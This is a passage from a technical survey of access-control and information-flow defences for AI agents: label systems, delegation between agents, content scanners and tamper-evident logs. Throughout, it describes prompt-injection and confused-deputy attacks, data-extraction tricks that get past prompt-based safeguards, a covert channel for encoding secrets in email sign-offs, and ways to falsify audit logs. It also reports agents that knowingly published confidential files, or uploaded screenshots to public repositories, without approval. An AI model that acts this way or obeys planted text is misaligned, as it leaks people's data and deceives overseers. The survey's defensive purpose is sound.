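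Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 company scenarios that they wrote, agents using APPA completed 535 of 600 runs (89%) and no attack succeeded. With enforcement off, the agents completed 88% to 93% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, and attacks succeeded in 30% to 38%. APPA reduced task completion more on AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark of 24 tasks. Agents using APPA completed 64% to 77% there, compared with 83% to 98% for unprotected agents, and again no attack succeeded.

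Most of the useful work on Bench-Corp depended on agents having ways around a refusal. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% when the researchers removed temporary copies, and to 35% when they instead removed the list of remedies. APPA stopped every attack in all three versions, so an organisation that installed only the checks would get the same security but much less work done.

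APPA completed about twice as many Bench-Corp tasks as two versions of FIDES that the researchers configured. But those versions lacked many of the rules that the scenarios test, such as which exact recipients may receive a file, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself. The researchers also did not vary how many tools were unlabelled, so the support for partial labels comes from the proof. Nobody has measured how often an unlabelled tool would stop an agent's work.

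### Data that returns in a later request

An analyst who needs to use the web after her agent has read ORCA material can start a new task with an empty context. This is safe only if the agent keeps nothing from the old task. If it saved the pump's delivery date yesterday, today's task starts with an Unclassified label even though that date, which is ORCA material, is still in storage.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, keep the label attached to the saved data. They were mainly concerned with attacks. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday tells it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA handles each request in five steps:

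1. A planning model receives the request, the list of tools and a short description of each saved result, but not the saved data. It writes a complete plan, made up of six kinds of step: retrieving a saved result, calling a tool, giving text to a second model that has no tools, showing something to the user, choosing between branches and repeating steps.
2. Before anything runs, a checker computes the label of every step from the labels of its inputs. It compares each tool call with the highest label that the tool may receive, which is the send test.
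3. If any tool call fails, SPA rejects the whole plan. The planning model gets no second attempt, because repeated attempts might find a way past the checker.
4. If the plan passes, ordinary code runs it exactly as written.
5. SPA saves each result together with its label and a description of what it is and why the agent wanted it. A later plan can use the result only through a retrieval step, which restores the label.

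The saved delivery date therefore comes back labelled (2, {ORCA}). A plan that puts the date in a web search fails the check, even in a new task, but a plan that searches for a ferry timetable passes because it doesn't use the date.

Because the checker checks the whole plan before it runs, it can also catch a kind of leak that FIDES allows. For example, if the agent requests a weather forecast only when the ORCA database shows a shipment due, the request reveals the shipment. SPA gives every step in a branch the label of the condition that controls it, so the forecast request gets the ORCA label and the checker rejects the plan.

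SPA also compares each item meant for the user with a label for the display, and hides items that fail. If an administrator sets that label to the analyst's clearance, SPA performs a read test on the final answer, but the tool will already have fetched the data by then.

Text that users type is less well protected. The planning model sees the text of earlier requests, and anything it copies from them into a plan gets the label assigned to the user's query. If the analyst typed an ORCA detail on Monday into a session whose queries are labelled Unclassified, a plan made on Tuesday could send that detail to a search engine.

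### The cost of SPA's checks

Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, so that later requests depend on earlier results. They ran the agent on GPT-5.4-nano. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 62.5% of the tasks without label checks and 35.3% with them. On the original single-request tasks, the rate fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

Most rejected plans broke the integrity rule, which stops untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions. An organisation that used only the send test would lose fewer tasks, but the paper does not measure how many fewer. Saving data under labels itself worked well. When an earlier request had saved the result a later plan needed, the plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time with checks and 95.4% without.

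The experiments provide little evidence that SPA stops attacks across requests. On the split tasks, attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time without the checks and 0.2% with them, and SPA had rejected the plan in two of the cases counted as successes. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to lie dormant in memory. Newer models also tend to ignore these attacks, which is one reason Kravchenko and colleagues did not use AgentDojo. In 160 unprotected runs on AgentDojo's office tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna never followed an injected instruction.

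### Labels on an agent's memory

SPA saves results from tools and from its second model. Many agents instead store short statements extracted from conversations, and one statement may draw on several documents. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) points out that earlier label tracking for agents, including FIDES, either trusts memory or leaves it out. SAFE-Mem labels each stored claim with its type, authority and scope.

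*AgentKernel* (2026) tries to avoid giving every memory the join of all the labels in the conversation. It identifies which parts of the conversation support a statement and searches for the lowest label that still supports it. If the analyst's agent reads in both a newspaper and an ORCA file that a port is closed, the memory could get the newspaper's label. This would keep more memories usable, but it risks leaking secrets. The agent may have stored the fact only because the ORCA file showed that it mattered, in which case storing it would reveal something about the file.

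In *AIM* (2026), a language model labels each memory with who may see it, so users don't have to. The access checks are only as reliable as those labels. If the model marks a private memory as shared, every later check will enforce the wrong label.

### Who writes the labels

Administrators have to write labels or rules for all three systems. For Flowsh, they label the original files and servers, and Flowsh labels whatever commands produce from them. For SPA, they have to set limits for each tool before the agent can use that tool safely. APPA lets them start with the tools that handle the most sensitive data, but they also have to write the casts and decide who may approve exceptions.

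A label can sometimes be derived from an existing setting. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, can mark data as private if it comes from a private repository. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, this code only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces them. For servers without labels, Microsoft offers a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools. For each tool, someone has to give the gateway a description of the output format, a function that computes the result's label, and a policy. As a shortcut, Microsoft also suggests labelling results as private if the tool requires a login. That is too vague for a classified network, because "private" doesn't distinguish Secret from Top Secret.

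SAMOS, another MCP gateway, needs only two labels per tool, one for whether it reads confidential data and one for whether it writes it. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes one case study, in which a planted GitHub issue instructs an agent to copy private data into a public repository. SAMOS blocks the attack when the agent tries to open a private file after reading the public issue. It would also block a developer who reads a public bug report and then needs her own private code to fix the bug. Ntousakis acknowledges that the design's main limitations are that the labels must be written by hand and that there are only two levels.

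### One user or several

The table compares the three main systems. The completion rates show how each system affected task completion in its own tests, but they can't be used to rank the systems because the tasks and models differed.

| System | Tasks completed without enforcement | Tasks completed with enforcement | People in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowsh, no approver | 94% (own tasks), 78% (Terminal-Bench) | 59%, 62% | One requester, files with different permitted readers |
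| APPA | 88–93% (Bench-Corp), 83–98% (AgentThreatBench) | 87–91%, 64–77% | One requester, recipients with different rights |
| SPA | 53% (single requests), 63% (split tasks) | 29%, 35% | One requester |

Some of the APPA tests come close to testing clearances. In one Bench-Corp scenario, a user asks the agent to email two executives a brief that combines a personnel file with a finance file. The chief financial officer may read both files but the controller may not, so only the email to the chief financial officer should go out. In a check on AgentThreatBench, APPA withheld all 30 messages to unauthorised recipients and delivered 24 of 30 to authorised ones. The two FIDES configurations blocked all 60 because their policies didn't link records to recipients.

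These scenarios vary who receives the data but not who asks for it, so they test sending but not reading. To test reading, researchers would have to give the same request to a user cleared for Secret and a user cleared for Top Secret, and check that only the second gets the Top Secret material. *GateMem* (2026) does have several people use one agent. It has 91 long conversations in which users share an agent's memory, with 2,218 hidden checks on whether the agent helps those entitled to an answer, refuses the others and forgets what it has been told to delete. None of the memory systems it tested did well at one of these without losing some performance on the others.

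## SEAgent: access rules when agents pass work to one another

So far the analyst's agent has made every tool call itself, but many organisations divide work among several agents, each with its own tools and permissions. If the analyst asks who first reported the delay at the port, her agent may pass the question to a second agent that manages the Top Secret registry of intelligence sources. The second agent has permission to open the registry, so it looks up the answer, which then reaches the analyst even though she is cleared only for Secret.

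This can happen without an attacker. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in a setup where an assistant served a user with limited permissions and passed questions to a specialist agent with wider access. Restricted information reached the user in 70 of 90 runs, and every model let some through. The specialist had a channel through which it could ask what the user was allowed to see, but it never asked. The assistant forwarded 70 of the 73 disclosures it received.

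When one agent passes work to another, the second agent's credential may identify that agent but not the user it is acting for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. Models also tend to do what an incoming message asks because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, developers generally don't train them to question the sender's authority. Writing the user's limits into the message is unreliable, since an agent further down the chain can receive the goal but lose the restrictions. *MasDrift* (2026) sets out to measure this failure.

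### Escalation with permissions an agent already has

SEAgent is a research system that checks each tool call against the path the request took to reach it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (January 2026), which introduced the system, defines privilege escalation as any agent action that exceeds the least privilege needed for the user's task. For example, if a user asks an agent to read a text message and it also unlocks her front door, it has escalated its privileges even if it already had permission to use the lock.

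SEAgent's definition of escalation overlaps with clearance but is closer to need to know. The analyst's question about the port requires the registry, so opening it is not escalation, even though it fails the read test. Opening an ORCA file that she is cleared for is escalation if the file is unrelated to her question.

The paper models an agent system as users, agents, tools and searchable databases. The system's state consists of the agents' contexts, the calls and messages they have sent, and the responses they have received. An attacker may control what trusted agents read and everything that untrusted agents do. This leads to five kinds of attack:

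- A malicious user gives the agent harmful instructions.
- A tool result contains hidden instructions.
- A searchable database contains hidden instructions.
- An untrusted agent misuses its own tools.
- One agent gets another to use tools that the first cannot reach, which makes the second a confused deputy.

In a demonstration of the last kind, a web search agent from an outside supplier asked all the other agents in a household system to unlock the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the agent with access carried out the request.

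### Rules over a graph

SEAgent gives each tool five attributes: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much harm it could do, whether its output is personal, and whether its output is trustworthy. Agents have one attribute, which records whether they come from a verified source. Databases have two, for trustworthiness and privacy, and users have none.

While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of who has passed information to whom:

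1. Each round starts with the user, the first agent and an arrow from one to the other.
2. When an agent sends a message to another agent, SEAgent adds an arrow between them.
3. When an agent requests a tool call, SEAgent adds the call and its arguments to the graph. It then compares the graph with its policies before the tool runs.
4. If the tool runs, SEAgent adds an arrow from the tool back to the agent.

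A policy consists of a goal (allow, deny or ask the user), a path to look for in the graph, and a rule about the attributes along that path. For example, if a request passed through an unverified agent, one policy denies calls to any tool that could do more than slight harm. SEAgent checks the most specific policies first and applies the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the call.

A clearance policy for the analyst, her agent, the second agent and the registry could look like this:

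```
Goal deny
Path user:$U -> agent:$A -> agent:$B -> tool:$E
Rule E.level == "TOP_SECRET" AND U.level != "TOP_SECRET"
```

The rule compares the registry's label with the analyst's and ignores the clearances of both agents, so SEAgent would block the call before the registry opened. This policy extends SEAgent's language, which can't refer to users or levels and can only test whether an attribute equals a given value. An equality test is enough for the highest level, but a Secret endpoint has to admit both Secret and Top Secret users, and compartments need a subset test. With a new operator for "dominates", the last line would become `Rule !(U.label DOMINATES E.label)`, which is the full read test.

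Another problem is that SEAgent's published algorithm compares a pattern only with paths that have the same number of steps. If a third agent joined the chain, this policy would no longer match, and SEAgent would allow the call by default. A classified network would need a pattern that covers chains of any length, and would need to refuse calls by default.

A policy could use the same graph for the send test, denying a call if any upstream source has a label that the endpoint doesn't dominate. Checking the sources one by one gives the same answer as checking their join. SEAgent has a simple version of this rule, which blocks an email if the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. But the graph's arrows don't record when data moved. If one agent sends another a harmless message and then reads an ORCA file, the graph wrongly shows ORCA material reaching the second agent. The policy can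 then block useful work, but this error doesn't leak anything.

SEAgent can make the opposite mistake between rounds, losing the record of where data came from. It clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each round, and a separate model picks which earlier results to bring back. The paper's formal definition links a restored result only to the tool that returned it. If the analyst's agent has an ORCA record translated and the translation is restored in the next round, the graph links it to the translation tool but no longer to the ORCA database. SPA avoids this by saving the whole label with the result.

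### What the tests measured

The researchers had OpenAI's o1 label the tools and then corrected its labels by hand. On 80 tools, o1's labels matched people's labels closely overall (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.95), but less closely on how much harm a tool could do (0.77).

SEAgent stopped every attack on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks of injected instructions. Against an unprotected agent, between 7% and 80% of attacks succeeded on InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack, and 39% succeeded on AgentDojo. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart, let through under 1% of attacks on AgentDojo but up to 55% on InjecAgent when the instructions came from a poisoned database.

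The researchers counted false alarms using 214 harmless tasks from the API-Bank benchmark. SEAgent wrongly blocked two of them, both of which used Wikipedia, an untrusted source, before recording health data or booking an appointment. In a separate run with its memory component switched on, SEAgent averaged 68% correct, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. The researchers call this difference modest, but on tasks with two tools SEAgent scored 50%, compared with 74% for the unprotected agent. Tasks with one tool took 5.8 seconds with SEAgent and 1.8 seconds without it.

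All these tests used a single agent. The only security evidence for delegation is one case study, in which SEAgent blocked the request to unlock the door. The researchers also ran 60 travel and mortgage tasks with teams of nine and five agents, but without labels or policies, because a language model simulated the tools. Those runs measured only overhead and task success. Checking the graph took 3 to 6 milliseconds, and the agents met at least as many of their goals as an unprotected team. Nobody yet knows how often SEAgent would miss a violation, or block legitimate work, when agents delegate to one another.

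*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a stricter system that passes a shrinking set of permissions from one agent to the next and checks each request against everything done so far in the session. The system cut successful data theft on AgentDojo from 75–100% to zero, but the agents' utility fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

### Is the lowest clearance in the chain enough?

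A natural rule for a chain of agents is to give the whole chain the lowest clearance of anyone in it. The calculation is the same as for a shared chat channel:

(n₁, K₁) ⊗ (n₂, K₂) = (min(n₁, n₂), K₁ ∩ K₂).

If the analyst has the label (2, {ORCA}) and the second agent has (3, ∅), their effective clearance is (2, ∅). The second agent therefore can't open the Top Secret registry for her, and it can't open the ORCA database because it lacks the ORCA compartment.

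This works for reads. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) also limits an agent to the permissions shared by every step of the delegation. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that permissions can never grow along a chain if each agent passes on only a subset of its own. The proof assumes that software checks every call and that the credential lists the permissions themselves, not just a scope (a short label for a set of permissions). Ma and colleagues tested a simpler version that carried the user's own permissions through to the specialist. In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the user, and she still got a response every time. Twenty runs can't rule out a rare failure, and *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) estimates that one leak in 500 attempts could expose data within five days at a company of 100 people.

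But the lowest clearance limits only what an agent can fetch, and an agent also learns from the messages it receives. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out that even when a sub-agent's access is limited, its parent agent can look something up and paste it into the sub-agent's prompt. Suppose the analyst's agent reads an ORCA record and asks a translation agent without the ORCA compartment to translate it. The effective clearance drops to (2, ∅), but the translation agent doesn't need to fetch anything, so no read test can fail. The software has to treat the message as a tool call with the translation agent as its endpoint, so that the send test blocks it. If an agent broadcasts a message, every recipient has to pass the send test. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) describes how changing the connections between agents changes who receives a piece of data, even if the task and the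 permissions stay the same.

Applying the lowest clearance can also be too strict. If an Unclassified agent only forwards the analyst's harmless request to the ORCA database's agent, and the answer goes straight back to her, the forwarding agent never sees anything classified. Counting its clearance would block the request needlessly. Only the clearances of the user and of the agents that handle the answer matter.

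Another weakness is that permissions can change while agents are working. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a grant that lists its permitted purposes, labels, operations and destinations. An agent can pass on only a narrower grant, and revoking a grant also revokes all those derived from it. In five tests, a worker tried to send data after its task had been cancelled. DelegateGuard blocked all five attempts, while a plain list of permitted destinations let them all through. But narrowing doesn't correct a mistake in the first grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to it, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

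Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove a limit of their method. A check that ignores a message's content and volume can't stop a secret from leaving through a permitted destination that outsiders can read, because it treats a harmless message and a secret one the same way if they have the same label. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9. All nine remaining leaks went through code-review comments that outsiders could see.

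The clearance egress rule would stop those nine leaks, because a public page isn't cleared for details of an unpublished security flaw. It would also block the legitimate review comments, because the agent that wrote them had read the same details. Someone with the authority to declassify the text would have to release the comments. Scanning messages for the secret text instead wouldn't easily solve this, since a scanner in the same study stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

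### A summary that comes back up

If the second agent has read the registry, the software must label its summary with the join of the labels of everything in the agent's context, just as Costa and colleagues label a tool's result. For a task that involved both the registry and the ORCA database, that label is (3, {ORCA}). The software should compare this label with the label of each agent that will receive the summary, and finally with the analyst's.

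SEAgent consults its policies only when an agent requests a tool call, so it doesn't check messages between agents or the final answer to the user. An administrator who relied on SEAgent would have to block the registry call itself, as the policy above does, because nothing would check the summary afterwards.

Blocking a call doesn't protect information the second agent already has in its context. If that agent kept one context for all its users, it might read the registry for a Top Secret officer in the morning, then answer the analyst from the same context in the afternoon without making a call. SEAgent prevents this by keeping a separate context, graph and memory for each user.

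*AgentSafe* (2025) assigns each agent a security level and lets information reach only agents whose level is at least as high as the information's. This would stop the summary if the analyst's agent were limited to Secret. But if her agent ran under a Top Secret service account, it would receive the summary and could show it to her. The final check therefore has to compare the answer's level with the clearance of the person who reads it.

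### A reviewer with a higher clearance

Some tasks need a person with more access than the user. Suppose the analyst has drafted an ORCA report, and a security officer cleared for (3, {ORCA}) must confirm that it doesn't expose a source. The officer's agent has to compare the draft with the registry. If the chain's effective clearance is (2, {ORCA}), the agent can't open the registry, so the review can't happen.

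*Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes several types of delegation, including full, limited and conditional. In all of them the delegate acts on the delegator's authority. The analyst has no authority over the registry to pass on, so the review has to be a new task that belongs to the officer, with her clearance as U. The analyst's agent can send the draft to the officer's inbox if the inbox has two labels, as a drop box does.

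The reply is harder. Once the officer's agent has read the registry, everything it writes has the label (3, {ORCA}), including the word "approved". Sending that word to the analyst is declassification, which the officer's clearance to read the registry doesn't by itself permit. An official with authority to declassify could approve two fixed replies in advance, such as "approved" and "speak to the officer". Free-text comments would be riskier. From "Delete the third paragraph", the analyst would learn that something in that paragraph matches the registry. Even the fixed replies could identify a source if the analyst submitted the same draft many times with a different name each time. The official would therefore have to limit how often the analyst may ask, as with yes-or-no answers in FIDES.

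## Detecting confidential content and tracing who caused a violation

A label check works only if somebody has labelled the data. Without labels, the system has to recognise confidential material from its content, and the simplest approach is to rely on the model doing the task.

### When the model decides what to withhold

In November 2026 Cyberhaven, which sells data security software, published a test of that arrangement. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), Cyberhaven's researchers simulated a company's marketing work and told agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could open relevant internal files, including customer data and board papers marked confidential.

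Five AI models made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclosed some in 57 of their 60 runs and published entire confidential files in 16. That leaves 30 disclosures in 40 runs for the other two models. *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 商傳媒, lists the models as DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1.

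The agents often recognised during the task that material was confidential, but published it anyway. Asking the user gave little protection. The simulated user always told the agent to use its own judgement, and in 69 of the 87 runs the agent never mentioned the material it was about to disclose. In 54 it published before the user had replied. An approval step of this kind fails if the agent doesn't notice that anything needs approval, whereas a check at tool dispatch holds the call either way.

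The test covers one imaginary company and one task, in which the useful figures sat in the same files as the secrets, so 87% is not a general leak rate. Software classified the results. People reviewed 29 runs and found a disclosure in all of them, but agreed with the software's exact classification in only 26. Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in the result, and it left its own product out of the test, so the figures don't show that the product would have helped. Of the two press accounts, 商傳媒 reports that the prompt explicitly demanded confidentiality, while Business Quarter mentions only the markings on the documents. The difference matters because ignoring a direct instruction would be a worse failure than ignoring markings.

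The send test would have blocked these publications because the agents had opened confidential files, and a public page isn't cleared for those files. It would also have blocked harmless reports because of label creep.

More capable agents may not solve this, because an agent that gathers more material to do its job well also has more to disclose. LeadDev describes another study of company agents, in which higher task completion often came with more privacy violations.

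### Three ways around a careful prompt

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested several stricter prompts as a possible remedy. In their main example, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental health diagnosis, which his ex-wife Emily wants to learn.

One of the prompts, which an automated search had produced, tells the agent to follow a fixed procedure. When a request for information arrives, the agent must check who sent it, ask Mark for consent and wait for a reply from his own account. Older attacks, in which Emily claims an emergency or impersonates Mark, extracted only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items. Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that don't look like requests for information:

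- Emily creates a shared page with a blank section for Jane's professional notes and asks her to fill it in. This extracted 52.2% of the items.
- Emily writes a list of true and false statements about Mark and asks Jane to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but whatever it leaves on the page is true. This extracted 75.6%.
- Emily sends a message asking for a one-word reply, "completed", while a separate shared page asks for the full details. This extracted 43.8%.

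Another round of automated search produced a new prompt, but the three attacks still extracted 51.8%, 69.7% and 39.7%.

The prompts fail because the procedure starts only "when a request for information is received", and the model decides whether that has happened by reading messages that Emily wrote. If she makes the request look like editing, the model never starts the identity check or asks for consent.

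### An interceptor and an isolated checker

FlowSeal, the defence that Shim and colleagues built, takes this decision away from the agent's model. It works like this:

1. Before the agent starts, the system registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. It can take these from existing settings, such as a document's permissions.
2. When the agent reads something, the software looks for registered records in the result and remembers which ones the agent has seen. A summary of two records needs permission for both.
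3. When the agent requests a call that writes or shares anything, an interceptor stops the call and looks up the destination. Trusted recipients pass and banned ones fail.
4. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model call compares the proposed text with the protected records. It answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.
5. After a refusal, the software tells the agent how to ask the owner for permission.

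The interceptor is mandatory and runs on every write, even when the agent treats the write as only tidying a page. The checker is isolated from Emily's messages and the agent's reasoning about them, but it does receive the text the agent proposes to write, which Emily may have influenced. A hidden instruction in that text could therefore reach the checker, but Shim and colleagues excluded injected instructions from their study.

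FlowSeal reduced the three leak rates to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. The researchers then removed one component at a time and repeated the shared-page attack. They measured usefulness separately, on harmless requests such as general advice on co-parenting.

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No instructions to the agent about FlowSeal | 8.8% | 74.4% |
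| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The row with no completed tasks is close to a strict send test. Every recipient in these scenarios was unknown, and the record owners ignored requests for permission, so the agent couldn't write to anyone. All the useful work in the full version therefore depends on a model correctly judging that a text reveals nothing.

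Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal sends protected content to an unauthorised destination only if the checker wrongly returns SAFE. On a classified network, a SAFE result would amount to declassification, so an agency would have to decide whether a model may make that judgement. The checker's host would also need clearance for every record the checker compares.

FlowSeal can also be too cautious. When the owner was willing to consent, it delivered the authorised information in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences it was tested against. This was partly because FlowSeal's agents asked for consent less often.

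In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack extracted 34.7% of items from an agent that used another model as an adviser, and none from an agent with FlowSeal. But the trial counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrases. The main tests used older models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1-mini. FlowSeal added about 1.7 cents and 37% more time to each run.

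### Aegis, a scanner for tool calls

Ordinary pattern matching is much faster than a second model. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a firewall that uses it to inspect each call before the call runs. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. A hidden instruction in the feedback makes the model request a database query with a second command attached, which deletes the audit log. Aegis handles the call in five steps:

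1. A small library inside the agent's software holds the call and sends the tool's name and arguments to a gateway.
2. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments. Arguments can contain lists within lists, so it searches up to 32 levels deep and collects up to 10,000 pieces of text. If it reaches a limit, it marks the call as suspicious.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, including database attacks, paths to password files and personal data such as credit card numbers. The arguments count for more than the tool's name, so a dangerous call can't pass under a harmless name.
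4. It checks the call against the organisation's policies and makes one of three decisions. It blocks calls that break a policy, allows those with low or medium risk, and holds the rest for a person. The agent stays paused for up to five minutes while a reviewer reads the full arguments.
5. It signs a record of the decision and adds it to a log.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its builders' test suite. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would hardly notice this, because a model often takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

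These results are weak evidence about spills. The builders took the attacks from known techniques, and only two of the 48 involved sending data out. Aegis covers that category with a single pattern, based on the size of the data and whether the call includes an outside web address. It doesn't check the user's clearance or label what the agent has read, so the analyst's search for a pump supplier would look like any other search.

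Holding a call for human review can also cause a spill on a classified network, because the reviewer sees everything the call would have sent. For example, a reviewer without the ORCA compartment causes a spill by opening a held ORCA message. The queue would have to send each call to someone whose label dominates the data's label.

### Why scanners miss paraphrase

enclawed has a scanner too, of the kind that companies call data loss prevention (DLP): software that applies rules to sensitive content and blocks or masks it. Metere gave it patterns for three kinds of text. It recognises classification banners and code words, passwords and keys for common online services, and personal details such as bank account numbers. Each match has a severity, and the software can replace serious matches with "[REDACTED]".

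Suppose a file has the banner "SECRET" at the top and gives the delivery date of a pump as 14 March. If the agent copies the whole file into an email, the scanner finds the banner. If the agent instead writes "the spare part should reach the ship by the middle of the month", the scanner finds nothing, because the email doesn't include the banner and the scanner's patterns match characters rather than meaning. Agents often summarise, translate and reword text, so they produce sentences like this even when nobody is trying to evade the scanner.

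Broader patterns would catch more paraphrases but would also stop ordinary messages about pumps and March. Metere calls the scanner a backstop and says it can't detect paraphrased content. By default, the scanner also accepts at most one mebibyte of text (about a million characters). Developers can have it scan only the beginning of longer text, but then it misses a secret near the end. Aegis is safer here because it treats any call it couldn't read completely as suspicious.

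FlowSeal's checker does better because it can compare against the original records. Paraphrase is still its main weakness, especially when the agent embeds a protected fact in a longer sentence. It also sometimes blocks a harmless message that only mentions a record by name.

Text scanners miss confidential content in pictures. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported a leak that affected more than 300 organisations. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked their agents for before-and-after pictures of a change, but GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a proposed change. The agents instead created new public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them. Some of the screenshots showed customer billing records.

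Heaton points out that scanners that look for passwords in code don't look inside pictures. And 93% of the cases involved repositories under an employee's personal username, which checks on the company's own GitHub account would miss. A send test would block such an upload without reading the picture, provided the agent's context was labelled internal.

### Why content alone can't settle the matter

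A better scanner would catch more leaks, but no scanner can catch them all. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved this in *LLM Censorship* for filters meant to stop models from producing harmful text, and the same argument applies to secrets.

Let P be the set of texts that a filter permits, up to some maximum length, and suppose that it permits some texts and forbids others. Take any permitted text x and any forbidden text y. There is always a reversible code g that turns y into x:

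g(y) = x and g⁻¹(x) = y.

If the model can apply g and the recipient knows how to reverse it, the recipient can recover y from x. A filter based on what the recipient can learn from a text should therefore have forbidden x. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text. Without information about which codes the recipient has, the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

An attacker could use a very simple code, such as a planted instruction telling the analyst's agent to end its next email with "Kind regards" if a shipment is due on Friday and "Best wishes" if it isn't. Both endings are harmless phrases, and a filter could not determine from them what secret the email reveals.

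The proof assumes that the recipient has the code and that the model will use it. If an agent pastes a confidential paragraph into a public report without encoding it, a filter may well catch the leak. Filters can therefore reduce accidental leaks, but they can't guarantee protection against an attacker who controls the agent.

Glukhov and colleagues mention the strong restriction of letting the model output only pre-approved texts. This makes the model much less useful, and the choice between two approved endings can still reveal one bit of information. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. The send test is such a control because it ignores the wording of the email.

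### Secrets made of harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, in which someone collects harmless answers and combines them into something forbidden. Their example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. A person who knows how such a program fits together can request each function in a separate conversation, and each function has innocent uses.

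Information can leak out in the same way. Suppose the analyst's agent makes three web searches on different days, for a supplier of a certain pump, a crane at a certain port and a harbour pilot available on Friday. Any shipping company might make one of these searches, but someone who saw all three in one search company's logs could infer that a particular kind of ship is probably coming in for repairs. A scanner that examines each query separately would not flag any of them.

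FlowSeal has this weakness too, because its checker checks each write separately. Shim and colleagues expect that an attacker could split one protected fact across several harmless-looking writes. They saw a mild version of this when the attack that used two channels leaked 2.2%, compared with 0.5% for the shared page.

The context label prevents the leak if the pieces come from the ORCA database, but not if they all come from Unclassified documents, because the join doesn't account for what the pieces reveal together.

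Software could record what it has sent to each destination and check each new message together with the earlier ones. Someone would still have to define which combinations are secret. The software would also have to detect when two addresses belong to the same reader, which it often can't do.

### A log that reveals changes

Since some leaks will get past every check, investigators need a record they can trust. enclawed and Aegis both keep a hash-chained log. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, in this case with a standard method called SHA-256. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same one. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

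hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n).

Here is a log with three entries. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | What happened | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enclawed starts with the government ladder | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent reads the ORCA logistics database | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | enclawed refuses a connection to a search engine | b94a | 2f60 |

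Suppose someone tries to hide the database read by changing entry 2 to "The agent reads the staff directory". The hash of the new text is, say, 51d8. Entry 3 still lists the previous hash as b94a, so the checking program reports a break. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks the chain.

Deleting entry 3 would go undetected, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain and nothing in them shows that a third entry existed. Metere acknowledges this and advises organisations to send the log to a separate machine or to storage that nobody can overwrite.

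An intruder with full control of the file can falsify the history and still leave a consistent chain. SHA-256 uses no secret key, so she can change entry 2, recompute its hash, put the new hash into entry 3 and recompute that one as well. A copy of the original last hash, 2f60, on another machine would expose the change, because her last hash would be different. Aegis also signs every record with a key that belongs to the agent. An intruder without the key can't produce valid signatures for her new entries, but she can still cut off the end of the log.

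Metere's enclawed also queues writes, because two parts of the program writing at the same moment might both use the same previous hash and accidentally break the chain. Each entry takes up one line, so an attacker could hide a line break in a message and follow it with a forged entry. To prevent this, enclawed replaces line breaks in messages before it computes the hash.

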